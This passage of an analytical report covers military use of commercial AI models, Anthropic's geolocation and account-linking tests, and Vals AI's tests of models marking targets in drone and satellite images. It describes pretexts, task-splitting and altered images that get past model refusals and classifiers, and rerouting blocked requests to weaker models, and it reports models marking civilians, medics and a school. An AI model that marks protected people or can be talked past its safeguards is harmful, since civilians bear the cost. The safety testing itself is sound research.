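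Even a clear win for the organisers might not affect the Pentagon contract. They want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports management's view that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. A right to refuse would also do little to limit military use of a general-purpose model. An engineer can decline to build a drone controller, but work that makes Gemini better at reading images helps both doctors and targeting cells.

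Staff protests have so far changed who supplies a targeting system more than what the system does. Maven continued without Google in 2018, with Palantir as its main builder.

### xAI and the other suppliers

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to supply AI for the classified networks before Google did, while the Pentagon was falling out with Anthropic. Nolan reports that xAI accepted "all lawful use". The contract papers The Intercept had obtained by September did not include xAI's classified agreement, so they don't show whether that agreement contains even a statement of intent like Google's.

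On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, plus Oracle, which the Pentagon added after naming the other seven. The agreement with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, presumably covers xAI's models. The published condition for all eight is "lawful operational use".

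That phrase may hide real differences between the companies. Amazon and Oracle rent out computing power that can run other companies' models, so their terms may matter less than those of the model developers. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it enforced that rule against Unit 8200. It is unclear from the announcement whether the rule applies on the Pentagon's classified networks.

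The Pentagon says it wants to use several suppliers to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one company. After its trouble replacing Claude, this is sound procurement. The Fudan analysis points out that using several suppliers also weakens each company's ability to enforce a usage policy, because officers who run into a restriction in one model can switch to another.

Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon regardless of what Google did. He thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might still have held out together for limits if Google had shown its independence earlier. The Pentagon would then have had to choose between accepting some of those limits and doing without three of the leading developers. By May, Anthropic was the only one of the three without an agreement, and the Pentagon had eight other suppliers.

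## Tests of what models can identify and what they refuse

A developer's terms only restrain customers who intend to follow them. To stop a spy agency with a false account, the developer has to rely on the model's refusals and on classifiers that screen requests. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and the testing company Vals AI each published tests of commercial models. Anthropic measured how well the models find and locate people, and Vals AI measured how readily they mark military targets.

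### Linking accounts

Anthropic's tests cover "find" and "fix", the first two steps of the kill chain, and mostly concern people rather than vehicles. Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis protects people from this kind of targeting more than secrecy does. Much of the data that would expose them is online, cheap to buy or already in an adversary's files, but somebody has to pay analysts to search it.

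For the first test, a model generated social-media activity on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook for people around two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. In 200 tasks, the tested models had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person and sort people into targets of interest, close associates and background. The 64 hardest tasks had features such as more accounts or weaker evidence linking them.

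Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The vision model in the earlier example marked 80 of 100 vehicles, along with 120 rocks and shadows. Its recall was 0.8 and its precision was 0.4, which gives an F1 of about 0.53. A targeting officer would want to see recall and precision separately, because poor recall means missed intelligence and poor precision can put an uninvolved person on a target list.

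Claude Mythos Preview did best at both linking and sorting. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, roughly matched the leading models on the easy and medium linking tasks but fell behind on the hard ones.

The difference in speed is easier to interpret than the scores. If all 200 files were of the median length, an analyst would need 500 hours just to read them, at two and a half hours each, while Mythos Preview would assess them all in about 37 hours, at 11 minutes each. An agency that once had time to investigate only a movement's leaders could then investigate everyone in the movement's chat groups. The Israeli army similarly widened its list of people in Gaza from senior operatives to junior ones.

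Anthropic says the invented posts were repetitive and artificial. This could make accounts easier to link if one character repeats a phrase on every platform, or harder if all the characters use it. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate how well any of them would do on real accounts.

### Locating a photograph

The second test used 6,000 real photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. Anthropic hid the location tags and gave the models no search tools. No people attempted the same photographs, so for comparison Anthropic used human results from 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street scene is.

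| Model or player | Median error | Photographs placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

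Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photographs. Their lead over champion players is large enough to make this plausible, though only a test on the same photographs could confirm it. The players had the advantage of being able to move around the scene, while the models saw a single still. But the players were also competing against an opponent, and the two sets of pictures came from different places. The models probably weren't relying on memory of particular pictures, since they did about as well on photographs from after their training data ended.

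Even the best result is far too imprecise for aiming a weapon. A circle with a radius of 37 kilometres covers about 4,300 square kilometres, and half the photographs were taken outside it. In the example of the wooded valley, the school was 200 metres from the launcher, so a location accurate to one kilometre would not be enough to distinguish them. Such a guess is more useful for deciding where to send a drone for a closer look.

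One photograph showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 located it correctly, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both focused on a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand. Sonnet 5's final answer was Wellington, and Opus 5's was Melbourne. A hurried analyst who looked up the name would have found a real pub in New Zealand and might have taken that as confirmation.

Anthropic also asked six models with web search to infer where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their 2010 posts. The four Claude models had median errors of 20 to 31 kilometres. At least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Most of these users had named a place such as a university hall or a street, while 17 were located through dialect, local sports teams and similar clues. Anthropic attributed the other 23 mostly to luck. At that rate, an agency that searched 100,000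 accounts would place about 8,000 within a kilometre of home, but it would need further evidence to tell which ones.

None of these tests measures uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. They mostly resemble searches for people in large cities. Anthropic did not test whether a model could locate someone in near real time on a thinly populated battlefield, which is closer to what a targeting cell needs. It did test how well models write software for weapons, but only in simulation.

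### What Anthropic found people doing with Claude

Real cases can partly make up for the tests being artificial. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance and conventional weapons. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to governments in Mali, China and Iran had used Claude to streamline surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

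In the case closest to target identification, an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help build targeting handbooks on American naval forces, with ship positions and satellite imagery, according to Basu (2026) in *Anthropic report*. American forces had reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran, so people on both sides seem to have used the same company's models for targeting.

A Chinese case supports Anthropic's argument about cost. An intelligence unit for religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The misuse did not depend on the strongest models. Only one case, which involved copying a model's abilities, concerned the Mythos models that did best at working out where photographs were taken.

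These cases show that people outside the laboratory already find the models useful for this work. Anthropic published them as the most notable it had detected, so they don't indicate how common such misuse is or how much of it the company missed.

Anthropic banned the accounts and added new classifiers against surveillance and weapons misuse, though its only example concerns weapons development. It says they will be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. The classifiers protect only the commercial service, since the monitor on Claude Gov could score a request but not block it.

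### Asking 14 models to mark targets

Two months later, in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested whether such safeguards would stop people from using commercial models to identify targets. They tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

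Researchers built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. They took frames from almost 200 camera positions to imitate drones that observe, drop bombs or fly into their targets. According to Antipov's (2026) report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов*, they then used AI to add terrain detail and video interference so that the frames looked like real footage. The models had to draw boxes around the military targets they identified.

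*You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes tests of how often AI models marked at least one target, first with a plain request and then with a harmless-sounding pretext. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 71 per cent of the time without the pretext. With the pretext, the rate rose from 36 to 82 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 6 to 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

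*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half the models complied immediately and almost all did after the pretext. Vals AI's summary goes further and calls refusals "uncommon". The descriptions may differ because a model that answers a third of requests could count as either refusing or complying, and because Vals AI's summary also covers its other two settings. The rise in GPT-6 Astra's compliance is the clearer finding, because it shows that the model could already do the task and that a minor change in the request overcame its refusals.

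These rates count a box around a tank the same as a box around an ambulance, so they don't measure how often models targeted civilians. A lawful user would want a model to mark tanks. Vals AI does report that models "often" marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers, all protected by the law of war. That is evidence of poor judgement as well as weak safeguards, but a model with a high compliance rate could still be good at distinguishing medics from riflemen.

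In a second setting, models reported whether they could see a person in a series of drone images. Each "yes" led to a simulated strike, and the model then saw the dead and wounded, but most models carried on. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to images of the aftermath. In one sequence that Antipov describes, Opus 5.5 stopped only after eight strikes, whose victims included children and aid workers. In one version of the test, Opus 5.5 refused to continue in about 90 per cent of sequences, but this fell to about 20 per cent when the researchers altered the images to fit the pretext.

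Vals AI notes that models typically refuse to decide on a strike, but it asked them only what was in a picture. Splitting a task this way can get past both refusals and classifiers, and in a real system the model might never be shown the aftermath.

No classifier blocked any of Vals AI's requests, even though Anthropic had announced new classifiers two months earlier. One likely reason is that Anthropic aimed them at people developing weapons, and a request to mark objects in a photograph resembles many ordinary image tasks.

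### The school in Minab, from above

For the third setting, Vals AI used real satellite images of the area in Minab where an American missile later hit a primary school. The images dated from 2024 and 2025. By then, a fence had separated the school from the neighbouring military complex for years. According to Antipov, the more detailed images showed children in a playground. The models had to mark and rank targets in 32 trials with the pretext and 32 without.

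| Model | Marked the school, no pretext | Marked the school, with pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials in one condition and 23 of 32 in the other, so the pretext made no real difference. With so few trials, its true rate could be between about 50 and 80 per cent. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the school in only 6 per cent of trials. It may have recognised the school more often, or it may have refused more often.

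The same doubt applies to the OpenAI models' scores of zero. If they had recognised the building as a school, the pretext shouldn't have led them to mark it in about a third of trials. They therefore probably scored zero without the pretext because they declined the task. Refusing would still have kept the school off a target list, but a military version that refused less often might have marked the school as often as these models did under the pretext.

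The test shows that a general-purpose model asked to find targets near a military base can repeat the analysts' original mistake, which weakens the hope that such a model might have prevented the strike. It doesn't show that Claude marked the school before the real strike, because Opus 5.5 is a later, commercial model and the researchers gave it pictures without the rest of a targeting file.

### The same request from two customers

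A request to mark the armoured vehicles in a drone image may come from a Ukrainian soldier defending a village or a militia planning an ambush. Without more information about the user, a model that refuses the militia will also refuse the soldier, and anyone can lie about who they are. Linking online accounts raises the same problem, because it can help police find a kidnapper or secret police find a protester.

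Armed forces have a fair complaint about refusals, because a refusal may do harm if a unit under fire needs the answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 31 public models. Its researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a military supplier, are working to remove refusals from military models. The Pentagon evidently shares this aim, since the disputed draft of its OpenAI contract called for "minimal refusal rates".

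Refusals still have some value as a limit. They apply to every request, including on classified networks where the developer cannot monitor use. They stop people who ask once and give up, and they slow down others, who have to look for a way around them. For uses that no customer should have, such as making biological weapons, a developer can accept some wrongly refused requests for the sake of safety. Refusals are less suited to target identification because so many of the people who want it are allowed to do it.

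The developer can also learn what the model can't tell from a single request, such as who is paying for an account, where they connect from and what they have asked over several months. Anthropic's investigators probably depended on such patterns, since a single question about a ship's position is innocent. Monitoring accounts is therefore better than refusal for telling customers apart, but it requires access to the requests and usually works only after some of the harm is done.

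Vals AI considers existing safeguards inadequate, especially against non-state armed groups, and wants developers to add safeguards and alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. Its case is strongest for protected people. A developer could train a model not to draw boxes around ambulances and surrendering soldiers, or to label them as protected, without deciding whether the user is entitled to look for tanks. A lawful army should want this too. Malicious users could still misuse the labels, but honest users would be less likely to hit an ambulance by mistake.

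### Models that anyone can download

All these controls depend on the developer running the model. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer doesn't see the requests sent to that copy and has no user account to close. The developer's classifiers don't run on the copy unless the user installs them, and the user can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

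In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The Next Web reports that the finished system ran on local models on the operators' premises, so Anthropic's ban on the account did not affect it. The ban may have stopped the consultant from using Claude to improve the system further.

A refused request can also go to a competitor's model. Basu describes a biological research platform that passed requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards when Claude blocked them. A targeting program could do the same automatically, and its user might never notice the refusal.

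How much Anthropic's safeguards matter depends on how good the alternatives are. Kimi K3 was no better than Sonnet 5 on median error in the photograph test, but it placed 16.7 per cent of pictures within a kilometre of the correct location, close to the 18 per cent for Opus 5, a much stronger model. A group that downloads such a model to avoid Anthropic's safeguards loses some accuracy, but perhaps not enough to make it give up. This is a reason to doubt that one company's restraint can keep the ability scarce, though it can still keep the best version from some people for a while.

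EconoTimes reports that, at the time of the study, Vals AI thought general-purpose models were impractical for live targeting because they were too slow and too large for a drone's computer. It worried instead that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage to help train a specialised targeting system. The original model's developer might see only the labelling, and the new system would have none of that model's refusals.

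### From a model to a targeting cell

Shoker and Dorsey want tests of whole targeting cells, but neither company ran one. Vals AI says it did not assess accuracy, compliance with the law of war or performance in real American military workflows. A cell's other checks might remove the school from the list, or they might make the error harder to see, for instance if an old database entry matched the model's mistake. Experiments also show that people follow wrong advice at very different rates.

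A high score in Anthropic's tests has the same limitation. A model that links accounts well may help a careful analyst find the right person, or give a hurried one more names than anyone can check. The organisers of a military exercise could test which happens by planting the old Minab entry and the satellite images among the staff's files and counting how many staff take the school off the list.
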